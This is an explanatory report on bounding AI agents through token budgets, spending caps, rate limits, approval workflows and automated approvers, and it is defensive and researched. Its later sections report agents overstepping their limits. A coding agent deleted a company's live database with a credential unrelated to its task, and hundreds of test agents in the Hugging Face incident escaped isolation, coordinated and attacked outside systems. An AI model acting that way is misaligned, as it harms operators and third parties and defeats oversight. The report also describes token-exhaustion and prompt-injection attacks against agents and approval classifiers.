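One of the sampled attacks cost $0.128 under a cap of $0.10 because the host added up costs after each turn. Ye and Tan's monitor overshot a token budget for the same reason, since the provider reports a call's token use only after the call ends. Agents working in parallel can overshoot further because each may start a call against the same remaining balance.

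*Bounded Autonomy* solves both problems by setting aside the most a call could cost before it begins, much as a hotel blocks an amount on a guest's card. Each call goes through four stages:

1. **Reserve.** The gateway counts the model tokens in the input, adds the maximum length of the answer and sets that amount aside. If the balance is too small, the call does not start.
2. **Dispatch.** The gateway records that it is about to send the request, then sends it.
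3. **Settle.** When the provider reports the actual use, the gateway charges that amount and returns the rest to the balance.
4. **Release.** The gateway passes the result to the agent after checking that it may do so and that the call had no unexpected side effects.

Suppose a task has a budget of 50,000 model tokens and has used 36,000. The next call has an input of 6,000 tokens and may produce an answer of up to 4,000, so the gateway reserves 10,000. The answer is only 1,500 tokens long, so the call uses 7,500 and the gateway returns the other 2,500 to the balance.

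| Stage | Spent | Reserved | Available | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 36,000 | 0 | 14,000 | 50,000 |
| During the call | 36,000 | 10,000 | 4,000 | 50,000 |
| After settlement | 43,500 | 0 | 6,500 | 50,000 |

The spent, reserved and available amounts always add up to the budget, and no call can use more than its reservation, so the task cannot overspend. The gateway has to make each change to these amounts in a single step, as with any shared counter.

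The method also works for a budget in money if the gateway multiplies each part by its price. The example call reserves $0.0033 and costs $0.0018 at the rates Zhang and colleagues list for Mistral Small 4, which are $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.60 per million output tokens.

If a call's usage is unknown, for instance because the connection failed, the gateway keeps the reservation in place until the usage is known, rather than simply resending the request. If the provider reports more usage than was reserved, a basic assumption of the system has failed, so the gateway ends the run.

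Reservations hold back budget that the task may never use. During the example call, the gateway must reject a second call that needs 6,000 model tokens, although 6,500 become available a moment later. The effect is largest near the end of a task. In the experiments, the maximum answer was about 16,000 model tokens for one model and 32,000 for the other. An agent with 15,000 left could not start another call, even if it only needed to write one sentence. A lower maximum would avoid this but cut off long answers.

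### One grant for each subtask

Another weakness of a budget for the whole task is that trouble in the first part can use up the money for the rest. The host in *Bounded Autonomy* therefore divides a task into subtasks before the agent starts. For a refund, these might be finding the order, checking that the customer is entitled to a refund and making the payment. The agent can plan freely within a subtask but cannot add new ones.

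Each subtask receives one grant of model tokens, once the host has confirmed that the earlier subtasks are complete. The host checks this in the business system, for example by looking up the order record, and does not rely on a message from the agent saying that it has finished. Retrying, restarting or renaming a subtask brings no new grant, because an attacker could otherwise obtain more tokens by making attempts fail.

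To choose the size of the grant, the team first recorded normal runs without attacks. A subtask needs enough to cover its reservations as well as its actual use. If its calls use c₁, c₂ and so on, and call j reserves qⱼ, the smallest sufficient grant is the largest value of:

c₁ + … + cⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ

Three calls that each reserve 10,000 and use 7,500 consume 22,500 in total. But the subtask needs a budget of 25,000, because the first two calls use 15,000 and the third can start only if 10,000 are left.

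For every training task, the team took the subtask with the highest need, and then found the level that covered 95 per cent of tasks. A level fitted to known tasks may be too low for new ones. To correct for this, the team divided the training tasks into five groups, fitted the level on four and measured how far the tasks in the fifth exceeded it. This produced a correction, which they added to the level fitted on all the tasks. The grant is then:

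grant = 1.02 × max(calibrated need, reservation for the first call)

The calibrated need is a single figure for each model and type of work, such as airline bookings. An easy subtask therefore gets about as much budget as the hardest ones, so an attacker can waste model tokens on it. The figure is also valid only for the model and tools used in the recorded runs, so a deployer has to recalibrate after changing either.

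Part of this procedure is hard to reconcile with the experiments. The formula treats a failed training task as having an unlimited need and gives a usable result only if fewer than about one task in twenty fails. In the tests without attacks, however, the agents failed at least half of the banking tasks. One small group had only three training tasks, but the formula needs at least 19. *Bounded Autonomy* does not explain how the team obtained a grant in these cases. If they used only successful runs, the grant may be too low for difficult tasks.

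Zhang and colleagues' results show a similar danger in basing a budget on the wrong kind of work. Their fixed cap of $0.10 was four times the cost of the most expensive ordinary session in their attack study, yet it stopped 9 of 24 longer tasks before they finished. A deployer should record the long and unusual tasks an agent will handle as well as the common ones.

### A recovery pool that never refills

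Some legitimate subtasks will exhaust their grants, however carefully a developer sets them. *Bounded Autonomy* reserves 10 per cent of the task's total budget for recovery and allows at most three attempts at it in the whole run. All subtasks share this reserve, which is never refilled, even from the ordinary budget.

Recovery can start when a subtask has used up its grant, when the gateway detects a loop or repeated errors, or after a temporary fault such as a timeout. The host first freezes normal work and checks what the agent has already done. It keeps completed actions and does not repeat any whose outcome is unknown. It then gives the model a fresh input built from verified facts, without the results that the gateway has withheld. Otherwise, the model would process the attacker's padding again and use more of the pool.

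An attacker can still interrupt the task until the pool is empty or the third attempt has failed. The task then ends incomplete, but it has used no more than its original budget.

### How the framework performed

The team tested the framework on τ²-bench, a successor to the customer-service tasks that Kamath and colleagues used for Agent-C. They used 354 tasks for calibration, 88 for choosing settings and 127 for the final test. The tasks covered airline, retail, telecom and banking services, plus a small practice domain. The models were Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

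The only baseline was an agent with the same subtask list and the same overall limits on steps and time, but without verified progress, token grants, gateway enforcement or recovery.

Without attacks, the framework made little difference. With Qwen, both agents completed 76 per cent of tasks and used about 180,000 model tokens per task. With DeepSeek, success rose from 83 to 86 per cent and token use fell by 1.4 per cent. Verification and accounting therefore added almost nothing to token use, partly because ordinary software did both without calling a model.

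The team then simulated three attacks at four levels of intensity. The first added up to four messages of 128 kibibytes (KiB) each to the model's input, where they stayed for later calls. The second inserted repetitive text into one tool result, up to 512 KiB. The third replaced up to four tool calls with false timeout errors containing an instruction to try again. The table shows consumption at the highest level of each attack, in thousands of model tokens per task.

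| Attack | Qwen, baseline | Qwen, framework | DeepSeek, baseline | DeepSeek, framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Messages that stay in the input | 274.7 | 212.8 | 221 | 189 |
| One very large tool result | 912.8 | about 211 | 720 | 186 |
| False timeout errors | 218.3 | 207.2 | 180 | 165 |

The framework reduced consumption by about three-quarters for very large results, but by only 5 to 8 per cent for false errors, because four short error messages had not added much to the baseline's consumption.

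The effect on completed tasks was mixed. With Qwen, the framework completed 43 per cent of tasks under the strongest version of the first attack, compared with 57 per cent for the baseline. Its success rate was three percentage points below the baseline's for very large results, but higher for false errors, at 48 per cent compared with 43. With DeepSeek, the framework had lower success than the baseline at the highest level of all three attacks. Three points on a test of 127 tasks is about four tasks, so the small differences may be chance, but the drop from 57 to 43 per cent is less likely to be.

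Much of the remaining success depended on recovery. The next table gives the share of tasks Qwen completed with the framework, averaged over all intensity levels.

| Attack | With recovery | Without recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that stay in the input | 58% | 21% |
| One very large tool result | 64% | 23% |
| False timeout errors | 55% | 31% |

Recovery used less than 40 per cent of its pool in each case. A developer who copies the strict grants but leaves out recovery should therefore expect an attack to stop most tasks.

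These tests compare the complete framework with an agent that has almost none of the framework's controls, so they do not show which parts are necessary. A simple cap on the size of tool results might have stopped most of the second attack. A single fixed budget for the whole task would have been another useful comparison, since it is much easier to build than a calibrated grant for each subtask.

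The framework can guarantee that a task stays within its budget only if nobody has tampered with the host or gateway and every model and tool call passes through the gateway. The provider must also enforce the maximum answer length and report use correctly.

Checking progress also requires a business system in which software can verify each result, and a task that someone can divide in advance. Customer service often meets these conditions. An open-ended research task may not, but reserving costs before each call would still work there.

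### Budgets on the value an agent moves

A budget of model tokens does not limit harm that takes almost no tokens to cause. For payments, the gateway can instead keep a running total of the money that has left the account.

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a daily transfer limit of 500. The gateway adds each requested transfer to the total so far and refuses it if the result would exceed the limit. If an agent has already transferred 350, the gateway refuses a request for 300, which would bring the total to 650, but allows one for 150. The gateway can enforce the limit exactly because each request includes the amount.

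A limit on single payments would allow both transfers, since each is below 500. Wu and colleagues tested this weakness in a simulated payment system where agents tried to split large payments or raise the limit. Rules that checked each request separately were 50 per cent accurate with four of the five models that produced usable runs. The accuracy of a language model acting as judge ranged from 43 to 100 per cent. The running total, combined with a rule that agents with low privileges cannot change the limit, was 100 per cent accurate and blocked no legitimate transfers. Wu and colleagues present the experiment as an illustration, and the perfect score follows from the rules if the software applies them correctly.

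The gateway must reject negative amounts, because a transfer of −400 would lower the total and make room for more payments. As with a rate limit, the total has to cover every agent and every way of paying from the account. Reserving each amount before sending the payment keeps simultaneous requests from together exceeding the cap.

The formal model in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* has two actions, making a transfer and changing the limit, and neither lowers the running total. A deployer who wants a daily limit has to add a reset. The cap then works like a rate limit with a fixed counting period, so an agent could transfer 500 just before midnight and another 500 just after. Over a 30-day month, a manipulated agent could transfer 15,000 if nobody stopped it.

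If the agent's software keeps retrying the refused transfer of 300, the transfer will also succeed after midnight, so the gateway should cancel it or hold it for a person to review.

A sliding log would prevent the double payment around midnight, but the allowance would still renew. To limit the total loss, the deployer can add a second cap that never resets, such as 2,000 for the whole task. Wu and colleagues' check would work the same way for this cap. Once the agent reaches the cap, someone other than the agent has to decide whether to allow more.

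## Human approval and bounded autonomy

When an agent reaches a spending cap, the gateway can end the task or ask a person whether to continue. Developers can make the same choice for almost any limit. Bounded autonomy means letting an agent act without asking within limits it cannot change, and stopping it or asking a person when it reaches one. These limits are hard to set because people stop reading requests when they receive too many, but if they receive too few, they may learn about harm only after it has happened.

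### Least agency and least privilege

OWASP's December 2025 risk list for agentic applications introduced the principle of least agency. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* (2025) describes this as giving an agent the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The older security principle of least privilege gives each user or program only the access rights its job requires.

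Two mail assistants can have the same access rights, including the right to send, but differ in autonomy. One sends whatever the model writes, and the other waits until the user presses "send". Least privilege permits the right to send if the job includes sending mail, but least agency also requires the developer to consider whether the agent needs to send mail unsupervised.

Sources use "agency" and "autonomy" differently. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines agency as the capacity to carry out intentional actions, which depends on an agent's tools, and autonomy as the extent to which developers designed the agent to operate without its user. An agent that can only use a calculator has little agency, but it is highly autonomous if it works through calculations all day with nobody watching. By these definitions, OWASP's principle, as TechRepublic describes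 it, is mainly about autonomy.

### Scales of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role that remains for the user.

| Level | User's role | What the user does | What the user controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans the work and calls on the agent for help | The whole workflow |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the tasks with the agent | Can edit the agent's work or take it over at any time |
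| 3 | Consultant | Answers questions and gives feedback | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may not be able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off on consequential actions and supplies missing passwords | Can choose in advance which actions need approval |
| 5 | Observer | Reads the activity log | An emergency off-switch |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four degrees of human involvement. At one end a person approves every action, and at the other a person may only audit the agent's actions afterwards. The two in between differ in how often the agent needs approval, such as for any payment or only for payments above a set amount.

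Autonomy scales for particular professions include similar roles. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani describes a common arrangement in software engineering, where a person gives an agent a bounded task and stays nearby. The person then relies less on watching the work and more on evidence the agent can produce, such as passing tests.

Feng and colleagues stress that a developer chooses an agent's level of autonomy and can require even a highly capable agent to consult its user before each action. They propose that an independent body certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. To find an agent's level, evaluators would first let it work alone, then add user involvement step by step until it succeeds often enough. A weak agent may fail the first round simply because the task is too hard, so this procedure doesn't fully separate autonomy from capability.

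A single level of autonomy rarely suits everything an agent does. A mail assistant can safely search the inbox without human involvement but may need approval to write to a stranger, so the developer has to choose a level for each action.

### Sorting a mail and calendar assistant's actions

Whether an action should need human approval depends mainly on whether someone can undo it, how much harm a mistake could do and whether its effects reach people outside the organisation. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, sorts actions in this way. The agent can freely read files and edit those inside the user's project, because version control, which stores earlier versions, makes the edits easy to review. Most other actions, including shell commands and changes outside the project, have to pass a further check.

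The table sorts actions for an assistant that handles one employee's mail and calendar. The limits are illustrations.

| Action | Can the user undo it? | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Search and read mail | Nothing to undo | Runs freely |
| Save a draft or add a private calendar entry | Yes | Runs freely |
| Reply to one person the user has written to before, without attachments | No | Five a day, then asks |
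| Move a meeting with colleagues | Partly, since they have already received the notice | Three a day, then asks |
| Write to a new address or attach a file | No | Waits for approval |
| Cancel a meeting with a client | Partly | Waits for approval |
| Delete mail permanently | No | Never available |
| Forward all incoming mail to another address | The rule, but not the mail already sent | Never available |
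| Change these limits | Yes, but harm may come first | Never available |

With a limit of five replies, the gateway sends the first five without approval. It holds the sixth and, as with refunds above a limit, shows it to the user together with the earlier ones. If the user approves, the gateway sends only that message and requests approval again for the seventh. It should not restore the full allowance, because an injected instruction could then trigger five more messages after one careless click.

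When an application reaches its rate limit, asking the user to approve more actions is more convenient than blocking them, since the user can keep working on a busy day with a few extra clicks. But a rate limit bounds the damage only if nobody can approve more actions. The developer can add a second limit of, say, 20 messages a day that the user cannot lift from the approval screen.

The gateway has to check an action's inputs as well as the tool's name, because the same mail tool can send both harmless replies and confidential attachments. Claude Code's check similarly takes into account whether code is going to a public or private repository. A new tool's actions should require approval until the developer has classified them.

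Reading mail still exposes the model to injected text. The assistant can read freely only because the rules in the other rows restrict how information leaves the mailbox.

### From request to approved action

Suppose the assistant proposes to send a price list to a client's new address. The gateway holds the call and asks the user to approve it. OWASP says developers can build approval into the tool itself or into the downstream system. If the mail service requires approval, calls that reach it through another tool need approval too.

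The user needs to see the full address, marked as new, along with the exact text and the attached file. Showing where the address came from also helps, since an address copied from an incoming email deserves more suspicion than one the user typed. The gateway should take these details from the call and its own records, because a summary by the model could be wrong, or persuasive in the way OWASP's agentic list warns about. *Singapore's framework for agentic AI systems*, by the law firm Withers, notes that the framework also recommends giving context in approval requests.

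The approval must apply only to what the user saw. One way to ensure this has four steps:

1. The gateway computes a fingerprint of the request, a short code that changes if the tool, the recipient, the text or the contents of the attachment change.
2. The user approves through a button that the agent cannot operate, and the gateway stores the approval with the fingerprint and an expiry time.
3. Just before sending, the gateway computes the fingerprint again and checks that it matches, that the approval is still valid and that the policy still permits the message.
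4. The gateway marks the approval as used, so the agent cannot send the message twice.

If the model replaces the price list with another file after the user approves, the fingerprints differ and the gateway requests approval again. The fingerprint has to cover the file's contents because a different file could have the same name.

An approval should expire because the facts behind it can change. A client might cancel an enquiry an hour later, or someone else might book a meeting slot. Thirty minutes may be reasonable for routine mail, but an approval based on a fast-moving price might need to expire after one minute.

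If nobody answers an approval request, the gateway should leave the message unsent, save it as a draft and let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on it. Sending by default after a delay would let an attacker succeed by making the request at night. An organisation with urgent work can pass unanswered requests to a second person. When Claude Code runs without an interface, it has no way to ask anyone, so it ends the process when it would otherwise hand over to a person.

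### How people respond to permission requests

All of this relies on the user reading the request. According to Anthropic's description of its design, users accepted 93 per cent of Claude Code's permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) later put the figure at 97 per cent. The acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether users are paying attention, because most requests are probably for safe, routine commands that careful users would also accept.

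Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which it would never run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

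The decline suggests fatigue, but fatigue cannot be the whole explanation, because more than four in five testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session. Some may not have understood the command, or cared little about a test environment that contained none of their own work. Developers might be more careful with their employer's live database. Anthropic also sells the product whose new default the study supports, so an independent replication with people working on their own projects would be valuable.

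Users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3 per cent of its requests for individual actions. The higher rate suggests that users read plans, but it does not measure how much harm they catch, since they may reject a safe plan just because another approach seems better.

In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20 per cent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

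Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each action to watching the agent and intervening when necessary. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is less convinced, noting that experienced users do not intervene much more often. The reasons for interrupting also weaken Anthropic's interpretation. Users supplied missing context or corrections in 32 per cent of interruptions, but in 17 per cent the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 per cent the user had already received enough help. Some of the increase may therefore have little to do with preventing harm.

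Human supervision also appears to decrease as tasks become harder. On Anthropic's public API, 87 per cent of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent in highly complex ones. These figures are upper bounds because the model that classified the calls sometimes labelled them as having human involvement when they had none.

An application that asks for approval too often can end up running without it, because some users turn the requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks switched off, and 62 per cent of users have used that mode or told the software not to ask again about shell commands.

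### Automated approvers

Anthropic addresses this problem with auto mode, in which a second model approves or blocks actions on the user's behalf. Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans in August 2026.

The second model, a classifier, reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which could lead it to a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which could contain injected text. As a result, it sometimes lacks relevant facts. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's number in a search or invented it.

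Each action first gets a quick yes-or-no check that errs towards blocking. Only the actions flagged by this check get a second, slower check. Anthropic measured the errors on three sets of actions.

| Type of error | Actions tested | First check alone | Both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked a harmless action | 10,000 real tool calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Allowed an overeager action | 52 real cases | 6.6% | 17% |
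| Allowed an attempt to leak data | 1,000 synthetic cases | 1.8% | 5.7% |

An action is overeager when the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised. The second check makes auto mode far less annoying but lets more overeager actions through. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, one user asked the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version that helped more than it hurt. Tying an approval to one exact action removes this doubt about what the user agreed to.

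In the tester study, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while the testers rejected only six that it had allowed. These commands were clearly dangerous, so the result is weaker evidence about ambiguous cases.

Data from real use support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the groups may have differed in their tasks or experience, and a model graded the sessions.

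In a harder test, Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it, partly by giving it more information about the systems it was protecting.

Anthropic commissioned another company, Trajectory Labs, to test 72 indirect prompt injections ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, auto mode had almost nothing to prevent, because only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded on average when the same models ran with no permission checks. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are more informative about automated review. Attacks on that model succeeded in 19.03 per cent of attempts with full access and in 5.83 per cent with OpenAI's own automated reviewer.

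Before these results appeared, the programmer Simon Willison asked two Anthropic employees how the company uses Claude Code safely. They said almost everyone there uses auto mode, and one of them, Cat Wu, said that Anthropic had "pretty much mitigated every attack". Wu's claim is hard to reconcile with the 7 per cent miss rate in Apollo's tests, though those attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.

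When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, so the agent can't keep trying variations until one gets through.

### How often an agent should ask

Anthropic opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action. It argues that such rules create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is whether people can monitor an agent and intervene. Its tester study supports the point about safety. If a tester had reviewed every command in addition to the classifier, the number caught would have risen only from 937 to 943.

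Constant approval also defeats much of the purpose of delegating work. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. Anthropic has a commercial interest in longer runs because it sells access to agents, but users who switch off permission checks seem to want longer runs too.

The argument for requiring human approval is that some actions cannot be undone. A user who checks the sent folder may catch a misdirected email in time to prevent another, but the first has already gone out. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise because people can test and review code before releasing it. In medicine or law, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default in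 most Claude apps on several plans, although its published test data cover only Claude Code. The company still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Both sides can accept requiring approval for a small number of actions. Anthropic estimated that 0.8 per cent of almost a million tool calls on its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that asked only about irreversible actions would interrupt its user about once in 125 calls. The estimate is rough, because a model classified the calls and Anthropic could not see what its customers' systems did with them. The rate would be much higher for a mail assistant, which is why the one in the example above can send five replies before it has to ask.

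People do not always read approval requests carefully, even when the requests are rare, as the 17 per cent refusal rate early in the testers' sessions shows. Where a single mistake would be intolerable, removing the function or capping the value of the action is safer than relying on user approval. Approval is more useful for actions that the agent sometimes needs to take and the user can judge quickly. For example, a user can easily check whether a message is going to the right client.

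### What official guidance asks for

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments in January through its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury lists human supervision and escalation protocols among the request's topics. *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative to Promote Secure, Interoperable Autonomous Systems* (Werner, 2026) reports that NIST started work on standards for agents in February.

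Riggs, Hamin and colleagues summarised the replies in May in *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (2026). Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents* (2026) found that the most frequent requests included least privilege, an enforcement layer with fixed rules and human oversight that increases with risk. Anthropic's response emphasised plan review, approval workflows and models that pause before high-impact actions. Deployers cannot determine from the request for information or the summary which actions need approval.

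Singapore's more specific framework describes continuous oversight of everything agents do as impractical at scale, and recommends that organisations define checkpoints where a person must approve certain actions, such as high-stakes or irreversible ones. LatticeFlow AI, a company that has turned the framework into a list of controls, gives the examples of editing sensitive data, deletion, external communications and payments. The mail assistant's table restricts most of these too.

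The framework also recommends that organisations regularly audit whether human oversight still works. Version 1.5, published in May 2026, adds advice to monitor how often people override an agent and how long they take to respond. The aim is to detect automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

A reviewer who approves 97 per cent of requests may be inattentive or may have a reliable agent, and a quick answer is reasonable if the request is simple. An organisation could learn more by copying the tester study and occasionally inserting a fake request that a careful reviewer should refuse, with the gateway set to block it even if the reviewer approves it.

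## What these limits fail to prevent

Rate limits, time windows and budgets restrict quantities that software can measure, such as the number of calls, the time or the money spent. Harm is often out of proportion to all of these. If an agent sends ten order confirmations and then one message that reveals a customer's medical history, the gateway counts the disclosure as just an eleventh message. A message limit protects people only to the extent that harm depends on the number of messages, and in several common situations harm hardly depends on it.

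### A single permitted action

PocketOS sells software that car-rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent (Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6) deleted the company's live database and the backups stored on the same volume in one call to Railway, the hosting provider. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the founder's account reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

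The agent had a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, it tried to fix a credential mismatch by deleting a storage volume. It used a credential from a file unrelated to the task. The summary in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* calls this credential broadly scoped, so the case also involved excessive permissions.

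Most of what is known about the agent's behaviour comes from the founder, Jer Crane, and the database's headline includes the word "reportedly", but Railway has confirmed the deletion. The call in this incident deleted the volume without a grace period, according to a reply on the company's behalf in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread on Railway's support forum.

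As in the Replit case, neither a rate limit nor a 15-minute credential would have stopped the deletion, and the request would have used hardly any of a model-token budget. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane describes a 30-hour crisis for a business whose latest usable backup was three months old. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data.

Delaying actions narrows this gap better than counting them. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) quotes Railway's admission that, until that week, deletion through its API was immediate, "with no way to undo it". Railway has since added a 48-hour wait, and Abdelwahab, writing on the company's blog, shows how the software starts a timed process that removes the volume later. By Crane's account, Railway heard about the deletion within ten minutes, which was too late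 to stop a nine-second deletion but would have left almost two days to stop it under the new rule.

A two-day delay on deleting a volume helps only if someone notices the deletion in that time. The PocketOS deletion happened on a Friday, so the delay would have ended on Sunday. The delay also applies only to deleting the volume. An agent with access to the database could empty its tables and leave the volume in place, so the company also needs backups that the agent's credential cannot reach. For disclosure, the delay has to come before the action, because a mail service cannot recall a message that a stranger has read. The service can, for example, hold outgoing messages for ten minutes before sending them.

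### One call with many effects

The call to Railway deleted both a database and its backups, but a gateway would have counted it as one action. With open-ended tools, one counted action routinely makes many changes. For example, an agent with a tool that runs shell commands can submit a three-line script that deletes 4,000 files. A limit of 30 commands a minute, like the one in Aravind's test, would count the script as one command and allow 29 more that minute.

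OWASP recommends replacing the shell with narrower tools, which works when the developer knows what the agent will need. When the shell can't be replaced, another system can often count the effects that the gateway cannot detect.

| What the gateway counts | What one call can do | What can count the effects |
|---|---|---|
| One shell command | Delete thousands of files | The file system, if it tracks changes |
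| One database command | Change every row in a table | The database, before it makes the change permanent |
| One message to one address | Reach a mailing list with 5,000 members | The mail service, when it expands the list |
| One program | Send thousands of web requests | A network gateway |

Databases are the easiest case because many of them can run a change and reverse it before it becomes permanent. Suppose an agent wants to mark one order as refunded but leaves out the condition that selects the order. The tool runs the command in a transaction, a group of changes that the database can reverse until they are made permanent. The database reports that the command changed 40,000 rows. This exceeds the developer's limit of 20, so the tool reverses the transaction.

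An agent could still change all 40,000 orders with 2,000 commands of 20 rows each, so the tool also needs a running total. The number of rows also doesn't reflect how much each one matters, because a single row may contain the password settings for the whole company. The database can reverse only its own changes. If the command also triggered an email to each customer, those may already have gone out.

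Coding agents usually need a shell. Developers can run them in an isolated environment that contains only a copy of the data, so a destructive script destroys only the copy. PocketOS had a separate staging environment, but the agent found a credential there that worked on the live system. Isolation therefore also requires removing every credential the task does not need.

### Small harms over many periods

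Any limit that renews lets small harms accumulate. A support agent might be allowed to open 20 customer records a day but need only about 15. Injected text in its stored memory could make it open five more each day and copy them to an outsider. At that rate, the agent could leak all 3,000 of a company's customer records in 600 days without ever exceeding its limit.

A cumulative cap, like the one on transferred money, helps if legitimate use has a natural total. A cap doesn't help here, because the agent legitimately opens thousands of records a year. The gateway could instead compare the number of records opened with the number of customers who wrote in. If the agent opened 600 records in a month when 450 customers wrote in, 150 lookups need an explanation. An attacker can defeat this comparison by sending enough complaints to match the lookups, but each complaint takes effort and leaves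 a trace.

Errors that no attacker caused are harder to count because wrong and right actions look the same in the gateway's log. An agent that answers 100 customers a day and misinforms 1 per cent of them will misinform 365 people in a year while working at a normal pace. A lower limit would reduce correct answers and errors in the same proportion.

Staff can find such errors by checking a random sample. If a share p of the answers is wrong and staff check n of them, the chance of finding at least one error is:

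1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 1 per cent of answers are wrong, a sample of 100 has a 63 per cent chance of containing an error, and a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance. If only one answer in a thousand is wrong, staff need to check about 3,000 for the same 95 per cent chance. Sampling therefore suits frequent small errors, and staff will find them only if they know the right answer.

### Agents whose actions nobody adds up

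In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, and had switched off some of the safeguards its customers' agents have. The agents used two models, an internal research model and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was also on sale, but none of the agents was a deployed product.

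METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the case with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack.

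Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) mentions a log of more than 17,000 events. Divided among 700 agents, that is about 24 each over several days. The real distribution was surely uneven, and the two organisations counted different things, but the average shows how a per-agent limit can miss a large combined total. If each agent were allowed ten actions an hour, 700 agents could together perform 7,000 an hour and reach 17,000 in under two and a half hours. This rate limit is hypothetical, since none of the reports mentions one on the agents' attack.

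Budgets have the same weakness. Ye and Tan's rule that helpers must share their parent's budget assumes the agents belong to one task. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents had separate tasks and no common parent. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that these agents pooled work and computing power across evaluations. An agent could leave its findings for others, so the work could continue after its own run ended.

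In a random sample of 30 agents, METR found that nine had at some point received assignments that traced back to a single coordinating agent. Some agents joined experiments that risked their own task to produce information for the group. A monitor that compared each agent's activity with its task would have detected odd fragments of a project, but no agent carrying out the whole project.

A deployer can narrow the gap with a shared counter for each outside organisation, which would add up every call to Hugging Face, for example, whichever agent made it. A cap on the number of agents running at once would limit how many times a per-agent allowance is multiplied, and separate credentials would show which agent took each action. OpenAI's technical report notes that many research workloads had shared one credential for an internal service until early July. A limit on that credential would have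 counted their actions together, but it could not have shown which agent to stop.

A shared counter covers only one organisation's agents. If five companies each run agents that send a website a tolerable number of requests, only the website's owner can see the total. Even within one company, a threshold high enough to allow the normal traffic of tens of thousands of agents may be too high to detect a few hundred misbehaving ones.

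METR's figures are approximate because its investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and some of the communication was missing from their data. The case is also a poor guide to how often deployed agents would do this. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when the models ran with the software and instructions that its customers' agents use. The incident does show what a large group of agents can achieve once such behaviour starts.

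### Actions that bypass the gateway

A gateway can only count what passes through it, and an action can bypass a safeguard without any hostile intent. At Railway, for example, customers who deleted a volume on the company's website had long had a 48-hour grace period, but customers' software that sent the same instruction through the programming interface had none. Because agents mostly use programming interfaces, the grace period covered people's mistakes but not those of agents.

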